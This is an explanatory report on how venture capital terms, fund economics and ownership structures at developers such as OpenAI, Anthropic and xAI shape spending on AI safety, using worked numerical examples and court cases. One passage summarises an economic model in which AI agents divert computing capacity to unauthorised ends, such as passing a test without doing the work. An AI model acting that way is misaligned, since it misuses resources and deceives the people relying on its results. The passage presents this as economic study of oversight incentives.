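# How venture financing structures shape safety investment at AI companies

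## How venture capital works and who finances AI developers

Venture capital investors buy part ownership of young private companies, expecting most to fail and hoping a few will grow very large. Google, Amazon, and Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, all raised venture money in their early years. AI developers' products could do more harm than those of most young companies to people who own no part of the business. How much a developer spends on preventing that harm may depend on who funded it, on what terms, and what the funders want in return.

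### One dollar's route through a venture fund

A venture fund is a pool of money, usually with a life of about ten years, that buys stakes in startups. Its managers put in a small part of the money, and the rest comes from limited partners, such as pension funds, university endowments and insurers. These partners can lose no more than they put in, and they leave the choice of companies to the managers.

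Suppose a pension fund commits one dollar to a $100 million venture fund. Managers usually charge a yearly fee of about 2% of committed money, so over ten years about 20 cents of the dollar pays for salaries, offices and lawyers. Many funds lower the fee in later years, so 20 cents is a high estimate. The other 80 cents buys shares in perhaps 25 companies. One startup might receive 5 cents of the dollar, as part of a $5 million investment by the fund.

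Startups raise money in rounds, selling new shares in each one at a price they negotiate with the buyers. If a venture fund invests $5 million in a startup that both sides value at $20 million before the deal, the startup is then worth $25 million and the fund owns 20% of it. When the startup later sells more new shares, the fund keeps the same number of shares but owns a smaller fraction of the company, which is called dilution. After two more rounds in which other investors each time buy 20% of the enlarged company, the fund's 20% has shrunk to 12.8% (20% × 0.8 × 0.8). The fund's stake still gains value as long as the company's value rises faster than the fund's fraction falls.

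Investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries rights that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks. One of these is the liquidation preference, which entitles investors to be repaid a set amount before common shareholders receive anything if the company is sold or closed. The investor who leads a round often also takes a seat on the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Weiss writes in the law review article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that startups are typically controlled by founders, investors or both together, and that this division of control lets people with different risk tolerances trust each other enough to work together.

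Startups rarely pay dividends, so the fund normally waits for an exit, in which either another company buys the startup or the startup lists its shares on a stock exchange in an initial public offering (IPO). If a buyer pays $1 billion, the fund's 12.8% brings in $128 million, and the pension fund's 5 cents becomes $1.28. If the 75 cents in the other companies returns $1.72, the dollar has produced $3.00 in all. The managers first return the original dollar, including the part spent on fees. They then keep 20% of the $2.00 profit, or 40 cents, as carried interest. The pension fund receives $2.60, a return of about 10% a year over a full ten years.

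If the whole portfolio had returned only 80 cents, the managers would have earned no carried interest but would still have collected their fees. The fund also has a limited life. Managers can often extend it by a year or two, but they eventually have to turn shares into cash, and a company that postpones its growth delays when they can do so.

### The forms of safety spending

Safety spending is the money, staff, computing power and time that a company uses to find, prevent or contain harm from its AI systems, including revenue it loses by delaying a release. It covers research, such as studying why a model deceives its users and how to train it not to. Before release, staff or outside evaluators test whether a model will help someone break into computers or make a weapon. The developer then watches for misuse after release and blocks it. Safety spending also covers security, especially for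 the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy and run.

Safety work takes skilled staff who could be building products and computing power that could be serving customers. It is also hard to separate from product work. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so two companies doing the same work could report different safety budgets.

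A developer that holds back a finished model for another month of testing may spend very little extra, but it gives up whatever the model would have earned in that time. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's application to list its shares, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before, which is growth of about 13% a month. If a one-month delay pushed the company's whole growth path back by a month, revenue for that quarter would be almost $2 billion lower, and the loss would recur in later quarters for as long as growth lasted. By comparison, a thousand safety researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $250 million a quarter.

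That figure is closer to an upper bound than an estimate, because older models keep selling until a new one is released, and part of the growth comes from customers still adopting existing models. But some evidence suggests that revenue does follow releases. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a slow first half of 2026, and that growth picked up after the company launched a new model in June. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models at a time when OpenAI's had improved.

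Fixed computing bills add to the pressure. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computers, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Spread evenly, the two contracts come to about $2.3 billion a month. If a new model is delayed, the computers can run older models or train the next one, but Anthropic still has to pay for them before the new model has earned anything.

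Much of the cost of delay also depends on whether competitors wait too. If every developer waited the same month, none would lose customers to another, but a developer that waits alone may lose some permanently. Its accounts will not list that loss as a separate item.

### Who supplies the money

Investors in the largest AI developers still include venture funds, but they now also include companies and institutions with other reasons to invest.

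Cloud and chip companies buy shares in AI developers, which then spend heavily on the investors' computers. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Such an investor can make money from a developer that never makes a profit, provided the developer keeps paying its bills. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees the stakes as hedges, because if an outside laboratory beats a technology company's own AI work, the company still owns part of that laboratory. Weiss adds that investors can also gain early access to new technology and talent, and the chance to create markets for their own products.

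Sovereign funds invest a state's money and may want data centres or influence at home as well as a return. Hedge funds and mutual fund managers mostly want the return, and they invest late, when a company is already large. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, does not fit any of these types well. It invests in OpenAI through its own fund and sold bonds to pay for its latest $10 billion investment, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese report on the group's results. SoftBank must repay those bonds regardless of how OpenAI performs.

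Public shareholders can sell on any trading day, so they don't face the ten-year deadline of a venture fund. In *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, Axios expects most institutional investors to hold shares across the large AI companies. An investor who owns shares in all of them has little reason to care which one wins, but some reason to worry about an accident that would hurt them all.

### Who owns the main developers

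**OpenAI** is still private. Its restructuring in October 2025 left a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares and Microsoft with about 27%. Pritchard (2026) points out in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that only the foundation appoints the board. Those ownership percentages are still quoted but are out of date, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the buyers took about 14% of the company, which would have reduced the foundation's share to about 22% and Microsoft's to about 23%, before counting anything Microsoft bought in the round. The foundation also has rights to further shares, worth $26.8 billion at the end of 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. SoftBank has invested $64.6 billion in total and owns about 13%.

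OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, then postponed it and went back to private investors. It closed the first $11 billion of the new round in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted up to $30 billion at $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026). The investors include the venture firms Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, as well as SoftBank, the hedge fund manager Coatue, the mutual fund manager T. Rowe Price and a group from the United Arab Emirates, according to *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI now plans to list in 2027. Deutscher puts its commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion.

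Anthropic has been a public company since 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg reports from the final prospectus that Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also has convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the terms allow conversion only while Amazon owns no more than 12%. The seven founders own roughly an eighth of the company and control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share. More than 400 venture investors have stakes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), but no venture firm owns more than 5%. Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures, two prominent backers, each own less than 2%.

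Anthropic's public offering came to about $93.5 billion, or about 8% of the company at the offer price. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that seven cloud and chip companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside the offering, with Google and Nvidia taking $10 billion each. Some of these companies now have several roles in their dealings with Anthropic. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers it loans towards the cost of that equipment and, since the offering, owns about $1 billion of its shares. When Google bought its shares, the financing that Anthropic could later request from it fell by the same amount, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

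**xAI**, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, raised several rounds from venture and sovereign investors. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, which raised $75 billion in its IPO in the summer of 2026. Investors who want a stake in xAI must therefore buy shares in SpaceX as a whole. Musk owns 48.4% of SpaceX, including some shares that are still subject to conditions, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO* (Chowdhury, 2026).

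Two younger laboratories look more like the startup in the worked example, but on a far larger scale. **Safe Superintelligence**, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. The venture firm Greenoaks led the round, and Alphabet and Nvidia also invested. **Thinking Machines Lab**, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Andreessen Horowitz led that round, and the other investors included Nvidia and AMD. Later rounds may have changed the ownership of both companies. Safe Superintelligence initially planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligent system. Under that plan, it loses no sales if it delays, but it depends entirely on its investors' patience.

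**Google DeepMind** and **Meta** have no venture investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, owns DeepMind outright, and Meta builds its models in-house. Alphabet and Meta are public companies whose founders control a majority of the votes, and both have paid for AI mainly from advertising profits. Those profits have limits, and in 2026 Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout, according to Axios.

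### Where venture logic applies

The standard account of venture capital, in which managers with a ten-year fund need a few enormous exits, best describes the younger laboratories. It also describes OpenAI and Anthropic in their earlier years, when venture firms helped to set the terms on which later investors came in. It fits those two companies less well now, because investors such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have no fund to wind up and earn money from a developer's computing bills as well as from any rise in its share price.

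The categories overlap. Amazon's notes from 2023 and 2024 convert into Anthropic shares at about $2.09 or $5.05, according to Technopolis News, against an offer price of $83. The offer price is about 16 to 40 times the conversion prices, a return that would be high even for a venture fund. With that much at stake, Amazon has financial reasons to care about Anthropic's growth, whatever its strategic aims.

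Investors without votes can still have influence. Weiss argues that control over capital or computing power can give an investor leverage over a startup's decisions even where outsiders formally control the board. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may put their own computing needs, or those of competitors in which they have invested, ahead of Anthropic's. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through those providers' marketplaces. If cloud providers that have invested in a developer push it to release sooner or test less, they are more likely to do so through supply contracts and sales channels than through the preferred stock and board seats of a venture deal.

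## Why a few large winners decide a fund's return, and what that does to safety spending

In the fund described above, one company out of 25 produced $1.28 of every $3.00 returned. Real venture returns are about as uneven, and that affects what a fund's managers want from each company in the portfolio.

### How uneven the returns are

In *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014) studied US startups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, and those produced about half of all gross returns. Many exit prices were missing from the database, so the researchers assumed that a company sold for an undisclosed price had returned 1.5 times the money invested, and that a dormant one had returned a quarter of it. A wide range of other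 assumptions gave similar results.

Investors' own records are similar. Horsley Bridge has invested in hundreds of venture funds as a limited partner since 1985, and about 6% of those funds' investments generated about 60% of their returns, according to *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital* (Dixon, 2015). *The Markets Are Great ... but Venture Outcomes Haven't Changed Much* (Levine, 2019) reports figures from the venture firm Correlation Ventures for the decade to 2018, when almost two-thirds of financings lost money and fewer than 4% returned ten times or more. In the most recent figures, from the data company PitchBook, around 80% of investments return no more than their cost and under 5% return 20 times or more, according to *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Stanford, 2025). The rise from two-thirds to 80% may only reflect which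 deals each firm counts.

Economists often describe such returns with a Pareto distribution, the simplest power law. The chance that a deal returns more than x times its cost is proportional to x^(−a), where a is the tail exponent. The lower a is, the more common very large returns are. For any a above 1, the top fraction p of deals earns this share of all returns:

p^(1 − 1/a)

The formula follows from two properties of the distribution. The lowest-returning deal in the top fraction p returns p^(−1/a) times the minimum. The deals above any cut-off return an average of a/(a − 1) times that cut-off, and using the minimum as the cut-off gives the average for all deals. The top group's average is therefore p^(−1/a) times the overall average, and multiplying by the group's size, p, gives its share of all returns. With a = 1.2, the top 5% of deals earn about 61% of all returns, compared with about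 14% if a were 3.

If the deals are of similar size, the figures from Kerr and colleagues imply an a of about 1.3, and those from Horsley Bridge about 1.2. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, estimated 1.3 from 1,808 early-stage deals on the investment platform AngelList. (Published estimates are often of the density exponent, a + 1, so Othman's figure appears as 2.3.) Othman fitted the curve only to deals that had made money, because the losing ones did not follow a power law. A log-normal distribution, which would arise if startups' values moved up and down by random percentages, matched returns up to about ten times cost but predicted too few larger ones. AngelList's best deal had returned more than 100 times its cost, which would be virtually impossible under that distribution.

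Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), at the venture firm Moonfire, use an a of only 1.05 in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy*. Their curve reproduces the Correlation figures well, with about two-thirds of deals losing money and about 3% returning ten times or more. But it implies an average return of more than seven times cost, which no large group of funds achieves. If no deal could return more than 1,000 times its cost, the average would fall to about two and a half times. With an a that close to 1, most of the expected return comes from deals bigger than almost any investor has ever had, so estimates of the average mean very little. If a is 1 or less, there is no finite average.

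Most small portfolios miss the largest winners. Othman drew random portfolios of ten AngelList deals and found that, before fees, about two-thirds of them would have done worse than an equal investment in every deal on the platform. Returns vary much less between whole funds than between single deals. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* covers 2,906 funds, most of them small. Among those that began in 2017, the median fund was worth 1.89 times the money paid in, counting shares not yet sold, and the top tenth were worth at least 4.08 times, as reported in Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026).

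Investors also struggle to identify the winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave startups when they first invested with the startups' eventual returns, and found a correlation of 0.1. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared real portfolios of startups founded between 2010 and 2022 with random ones drawn from the same years, industries and regions, and found that the real portfolios were no more likely to contain very large successes. The study had no company valuations, so it used a rough substitute, measuring success by how much larger a startup's next funding round was than its last. The random portfolios also contained only companies that some venture investor had already chosen, so the result does not mean that venture investors as a group choose no better than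 chance.

An investor who cannot tell early which company will win has a reason to want every company run as a possible winner. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Founders Fund, has written that each company in a good portfolio "must have the potential to succeed at vast scale". *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) quotes this line and argues that investors pursue outliers through how they govern companies as well as how they select them.

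### A fast fund and a careful fund

Suppose a $100 million fund charges no fees and makes 20 investments of $5 million each. Its managers can encourage all 20 companies to be fast or all 20 to be careful. A fast company has a 5% chance of returning $500 million to the fund. A careful one has a 60% chance of returning $15 million. Companies that fail return nothing, and each one's success is independent of the others'.

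| | Fast | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return per company | $25 million | $9 million |
| Expected return for the fund | $500 million | $180 million |
| Chance that the fund loses money | 36% | 0.6% |
| Expected carried interest | $87 million | $16 million |

The fast fund loses money only if all 20 companies fail, which has a probability of 0.95^20, or about 36%. Otherwise the managers receive 20% of everything the fund returns above $100 million. Their expected carried interest is more than five times as high as in the careful fund, despite the high chance of earning none.

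Most of that difference exists because the fast strategy is worth more on average. Broughman and Wansley compare carried interest to a stock option, since managers share in a fund's profits but not in its losses. That asymmetry accounts for only $7 million here. If the managers had to cover 20% of any loss, their expected pay in the fast fund would still be $80 million.

The option matters more when the strategies are closer in value. Suppose the fast company's chance of success were only 1.8%, giving it the same $9 million expected return as the careful company. The managers' expected carried interest would be about $30 million in the fast fund, nearly double the $16 million in the careful one, and the limited partners' expected share would be smaller by the difference. If managers cared only about expected carried interest, they would prefer the fast strategy until its chance of success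 fell to just below 1%. At that point, the fund would get back an average of $98 million of its $100 million.

Few managers would go that far, because about 82% of such funds would have no winner, and a manager without one after ten years would have trouble raising another fund. But some venture investors have been accused of milder versions. Broughman and Wansley describe a lawsuit in which common shareholders of Good Technology, a software company, claimed that venture investors on its board refused a stock market listing because it would not have earned them carried interest. The investors waited for a better exit, but it never came.

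The best funds appear to take more risk. In the Horsley Bridge data, Dixon found that great funds lost money on individual deals more often than good funds did. But Dixon sorted the funds by their returns, so some of the great ones may have taken the same risks as others and been luckier.

The more uneven a fund's returns already are, the more it gains from pushing for outliers. In an example from the CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, 50-fold winners supply about a fifth of a portfolio's total return. Making them 10% more common raises the gross return by only about 2%, from 2.6 to 2.65 times cost. In the fast fund, extreme winners supply the entire return, so the same change would raise it by 10%. A typical fund probably falls between these two examples.

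Now suppose that being fast adds 2 percentage points to the chance that a company causes $1 billion of harm to outsiders, for instance because criminals use its model to shut down hospital computers. For each company, outsiders lose an expected $20 million and the fund gains an expected $16 million, the difference between the two expected returns. Over 20 companies, outsiders lose an expected $400 million and the fund gains $320 million. If companies that fail are as likely to cause the harm as companies that succeed, on average 19 of the 20 will impose this risk on outsiders and return nothing to the fund.

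Speed may still be good on balance, because people other than the fund also gain from it. If the fund owns a fifth of each company and the other shareholders gain in proportion, the owners together gain $80 million per company, four times what outsiders lose. Customers may benefit too. But the fund would prefer speed just as strongly if the possible harm were $10 billion, as long as it paid for none of that harm.

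### The term missing from the owners' calculation

A small model makes this more precise. Let s be what a company spends on safety and h(s) the chance of a serious accident. The chance falls as s rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident costs the owners L, which includes lost sales and any damages they pay. It costs outsiders D on top of whatever damages they receive. If the company is worth V before any of this, the owners choose s to maximise

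V − s − h(s)L

They keep spending until the last dollar saves them exactly one dollar of expected loss. Here h′(s) is the change in the accident chance from one more dollar, which is negative:

Private optimum: −h′(s) × L = 1

Someone who counted everybody's losses would keep spending until

Social optimum: −h′(s) × (L + D) = 1

The first condition omits −h′(s) × D, the harm to outsiders that one more dollar would prevent. Because each dollar prevents less harm than the last, owners who ignore this term stop spending too early.

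As an invented example, suppose the chance of an accident is 10% with no safety spending and falls to 10%/(1 + s) when the company spends s million dollars. If an accident would cost the owners $1 billion, they spend $9 million, which lowers the chance to 1%. If it would also cost outsiders $3 billion, the best amount for society as a whole is $19 million, which lowers the chance to 0.5%. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on firms that deploy AI systems which attackers might exploit, uses a model with the same structure. A planner who counts outside losses faces the same problem as the firm, except that the expected loss is multiplied by 1 + e, where e is outside harm as a multiple of the firm's loss. The planner never deploys more AI than the firm would, and sometimes deploys none.

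Harm to paying customers is partly in L already, because customers will pay more for a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. In the basic version, only the agencies suffer when the system gives bad advice. The supplier still has a reason to make the system safer, because it can then negotiate higher fees. But it gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. The agencies, by contrast, generally invest more than would maximise their joint profits, because they compete with each other. The model covers frequent, smaller errors and leaves out catastrophes.

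A hospital patient harmed by someone else's use of a model has no contract with the model's developer and pays it no fee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a typical market failure, citing sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread over many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. Such harm falls almost entirely under D, regardless of who owns the company.

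### What limited liability does, and what venture finance adds

Limited liability, which applies to nearly every company, means shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. A company with $500 million that causes $1 billion of harm can pay for at most half of it, and a company that has already failed can pay nothing. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes.

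In the example above, the fund would still prefer the fast strategy even if courts made companies pay every dollar they could. This assumes that the $500 million from a successful fast company is everything the company has. If accidents are as likely at failed companies as at successful ones, expected damages are $0.5 million per company, against $20 million of expected harm. If only successful companies are large enough to cause such harm, expected damages rise to $10 million, and the fund's gain from speed falls from $16 million to $6 million.

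This incentive doesn't depend on venture capital, since a family-owned chemical plant with few assets has it too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI. It notes that large firms can also be judgment-proof and that studies of environmental liability find strong evidence of the effect.

Diversification makes owners more willing to accept a strategy that usually fails, even if it harms no one outside the company. A person whose savings are all in one fast company has a 95% chance of ending up with nothing. Founders are often in roughly that position, which makes many of them cautious. The 20-company fund has a 36% chance of ending up with nothing, and a pension fund with money in ten such funds has less than one chance in 10,000, so long as the companies succeed or fail independently. The pension fund can therefore ignore the risk of any one company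 and judge strategies by their average return.

AI investors may be less diversified than this suggests. According to Stanford, the ten largest US venture deals took 38.9% of the money invested in the first nine months of 2025. PitchBook's *2025 Annual US VC Valuations and Returns Report* puts the ten most valuable private companies at 51.8% of the total value of US startups worth more than $1 billion, up from 18.5% in 2022. Several of these are AI companies, and a single accident or a fall in demand for AI could hurt them all at once.

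Investors whose holdings span the economy have some reason to prevent a loss that would hit all of it. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, explains in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* why that reason can be too weak. In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which may use some of it for an unauthorised purpose, such as passing a test without doing the work. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the higher the chance of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor allows for that loss when deciding how much to invest, but treats its probability as fixed because one investor's decision barely changes the total capacity diverted.

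In the version with a single industry, investors may build too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut can leave people better off. With two industries, the result can reverse. Firms in Pinter's model can also pay for checks on their agents. If every firm checks more and nothing else changes, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents have a new reason to divert capacity, which offsets part of the benefit. A coordinated shift of money from capacity to checking can still raise welfare. In the simpler model above, this means part of D falls on the investors themselves, but they cannot act on it individually. The model is theoretical, and Pinter asked AI systems to suggest plausible values for it. With the central values they suggested, there was relatively little diversion and little extra danger from the common loss.

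A fund's limited life makes delay expensive. If the pension fund in the first example had received its $2.60 a year later, its annual return would have been 9.1% instead of 10.0%. Kerr and colleagues observe that venture investors favour industries where a success can pay off quickly, and largely gave up on renewable energy startups, which needed large factories and a long time.

A fund that has sold its shares also has nothing to lose from a later accident, but buyers who know about a danger will pay less for the shares, so the fund bears that cost when it sells. The fund can ignore only the dangers that buyers cannot see or do not believe in. There could be many of these at AI developers, since outsiders have difficulty judging how likely a model is to cause serious harm.

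Finally, uneven returns raise the cost to a fund of any safety measure that slows a company down. A measure that lowers a company's chance of success by one percentage point costs the fast fund an expected $5 million, as much as its original investment. The same reduction costs the careful fund $150,000. This fits law professor Elizabeth Pollman's observation in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that venture investors often worry less about losing money on one company than about missing a huge success or selling it too soon.

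### When a company has a lot to lose

The fund's dependence on one winner can also favour safety. Once the fund has found the company whose gains will cover the losses on its other investments, an accident at that company could wipe out most of the fund's return.

Several of Anthropic's venture investors are in this position. Sound Ventures invested about $435 million from 2023 onwards, and its stake was worth about $7 billion, or 16 times the investment, around the time of Anthropic's public offering (John, 2026, *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake*). Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed each had a stake of about $25 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms are in line to make at least ten times their money.

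In the model, L rises with the value of the company. If an accident would destroy all of that value, then under the same invented accident curve, a company worth $10 million or less would spend nothing on safety. One worth $1 billion would spend $9 million, and one worth $1 trillion about $315 million. So the argument that venture money discourages safety spending is most convincing for young companies with little to lose.

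The option in carried interest also stops rewarding risk once a fund has large gains. Suppose a fund that cost $100 million now owns shares in a company worth $1.6 billion, and the company could take a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower the value of those shares by half. The managers' expected carried interest is $300 million whether or not the company takes the gamble. They have no reason to want it, and they have a good reason to oppose it if most of their personal wealth depends on the fund.

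That changes for a fund that recently bought the same shares for $100 million. If they are still worth $100 million, its managers would earn nothing by selling today. The same gamble gives them an even chance of earning $10 million, which raises their expected carried interest from zero to $5 million. Late investors with carried interest can therefore want more risk than early ones, even though they own identical shares. However, PitchBook's *A Fork in the Road* (2025) finds that returns cluster closer to the median for investments in a company's fourth major round or later than for early ones, while the company has to reach a much higher exit value to reward late investors.

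A higher company value does much less to encourage waiting, because the cost of delay rises with it. If a month's delay costs 2% of the company's value and an accident would destroy half of that value, the owners gain from waiting only if the month lowers the chance of an accident by more than 4 percentage points. This threshold is the same whether the company is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion. But a more valuable company can more easily afford extra safety researchers, because their salaries don't depend on its share price.

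A company worth a great deal can also lose its position to a competitor. If its owners think being overtaken is more likely than a serious accident, they may hurry because they have more to lose. Their choice depends largely on whether customers, courts and regulators would hold that particular company responsible for an accident.

Growth in L also does not reduce D. In the example with the invented curve, suppose the owners' loss and the outsiders' loss both grew 1,000-fold, as might happen if the company's models spread through the economy as its value rose. The owners would then spend $315 million, up from $9 million, but the social optimum would be about $631 million. The shortfall would have grown from $10 million to about $316 million.

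If this account is right, safety budgets should grow as developers become more valuable, and the money should go first to problems that would drive away customers, such as unreliable answers or a stolen model. Work on harms that no one could trace to the developer should grow more slowly, and so should the time developers wait before a release. Total budgets, where developers disclose them, can show only whether safety spending grows with a developer's value.

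## How share terms and founder benefits encourage risk

A founder whose wealth is all in one company cannot spread risk the way a fund does. The first few million dollars would also change that founder's life far more than the last few hundred million.

Economists often describe this attitude with a square-root rule, under which four times the money is worth only twice as much to its owner. So an even chance of $100 million or nothing is worth the same as a certain $25 million. A founder whose only asset was the fund's stake in one company from the earlier example would value the fast stake at $1.25 million and the careful one at $5.4 million. The founder would choose to be careful, although the fast stake is worth far more on average.

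Investors can look for founders who enjoy risk, but Broughman and Wansley doubt that this solves the problem. Many promising startups have several founders, and at least one is probably cautious. Broughman and Wansley also cite research finding that about three quarters of founders receive nothing when investors exit. They argue that venture investors persuade cautious founders to gamble, partly through the terms of the shares and partly through personal benefits that are not written into any contract.

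### A certain sale or a gamble

Suppose investors pay $50 million for preferred shares that make up 25% of a startup. Their liquidation preference entitles them to the first $50 million of any sale. They can instead convert their shares into common stock and take 25% of the price, which pays them more only if the price is above $200 million.

A buyer now offers $60 million. The owners can accept, or refuse and try a strategy with a 10% chance of a $1 billion sale and a 90% chance of nothing.

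| | Certain $60 million sale | 10% chance of $1 billion (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | $50 million | $25 million |
| Common shareholders | $10 million | $75 million |
| Total | $60 million | $100 million |

On average, the gamble costs the investors half their money and pays the common shareholders 7.5 times as much as the sale. If they cared only about average payouts, common shareholders would gamble when the chance of success was above 1.3%, but investors only when it was above 20%. The owners as a group gain from gambling when the chance is above 6%, and everyone would have that threshold if the investors held common stock.

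A founder who follows the square-root rule and has no other wealth is more cautious. If the company had only common stock, this founder would need a 24.5% chance of success to refuse the sale. The preference lowers that to 11.5% because the founder gets much less from the sale. This strongly encourages risk, but the founder would still narrowly reject the gamble in the table.

The incentive to take risks is weaker when a company has raised little money compared with its value. If Safe Superintelligence's investors have an ordinary liquidation preference, their April 2025 investment entitles them to be paid first in a sale, up to about 6% of the company's valuation. The equivalent figure at Thinking Machines Lab is about 17%. The founders of both companies could sell for far less than those valuations and still become very rich. Preferred shares also usually convert into common stock when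 a company goes public, so the preference should matter little at Anthropic now.

### The sale of Trados

Trados, a translation software company, took venture money from 2000 to prepare for a stock market listing. Its revenue grew every year, but not fast enough for its investors. According to a Delaware judge's ruling, *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), the board dismissed the chief executive in 2004, hired another, and adopted a plan that would pay senior managers part of the proceeds from any sale of the company before shareholders received anything.

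In July 2005 a competitor, SDL, bought Trados for $60 million. The preferred shareholders had a liquidation preference of $57.9 million, which would have left $2.1 million for the common shareholders. But under the plan, the managers took the first $7.8 million, so the preferred shareholders received $52.2 million and the common shareholders got nothing.

One common shareholder sued, and Laster found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest. Co-founder Jochen Hummel, who sat on the board, received about $1.1 million under the plan, including an increase just before the sale. An ordinary common shareholder would have had good reason to hold out for a higher price, but the plan gave Hummel a reason to sell. Investors who want caution can therefore pay a founder to accept it, even when the share terms encourage a gamble.

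The venture directors also had a reason to sell that was unrelated to the preference. Sameer Gandhi, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, testified that his time was limited and better spent on something new that had a chance of great success. A company growing by 25% a year was of little use to his fund.

The directors still won the case. Laster concluded that the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale, because Trados had no realistic prospect of growing enough to pay off the preference and leave anything for common shareholders. The case is therefore good evidence that the two groups' interests conflicted, but not that the investors gave up a valuable gamble.

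A liquidation preference makes investors cautious only if the money it protects matters to their fund. At Good Technology, the software company whose common shareholders also sued, venture investors wanted to take more risk. In March 2015 the board dismissed an $825 million offer because it expected the company to go public at a valuation of $1 billion or more. When results disappointed, one director urged a quick sale, but a venture investor on the board said he would not accept less than $1.5 billion. The company sold for $425 million that September, and the lawsuit was settled for $52 million.

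### Broughman and Wansley's model

In the table above, the investors' stake and the two choices are fixed. Broughman and Wansley ask what deal the founder and investors would agree on when both know how it will affect the founder's later decisions.

In the main example, a founder with no savings needs $20 million, half in each of two rounds. Many investors compete for the deal, so they expect only to break even, and any surplus goes to the founder. After the first round, the founder picks a strategy, which no contract can specify in advance. Good or bad news then arrives with equal probability, and investors use it to price the second round. Another 50-50 chance then determines the company's sale price.

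With the low-risk strategy, the company sells for either $12 million or $25 million after bad news and either $20 million or $75 million after good news. With the high-risk strategy, it sells for either nothing or $50 million after bad news and either nothing or $150 million after good news. The investors may hold common stock or participating preferred stock, whose owners get their money back first and then share in what remains.

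| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the company | $33 million | $50 million |
| Worth to the founder if investors hold common stock | $18.9 million | $17.8 million |
| Worth to the founder if investors hold participating preferred | $5.8 million | $14.9 million |

The second and third rows give the certain payment, calculated with the square-root rule, that the founder would value as highly as the uncertain one. They leave out the first-round investors' share, which would reduce both columns by the same proportion. The founder chooses low risk with common stock and high risk with preferred stock.

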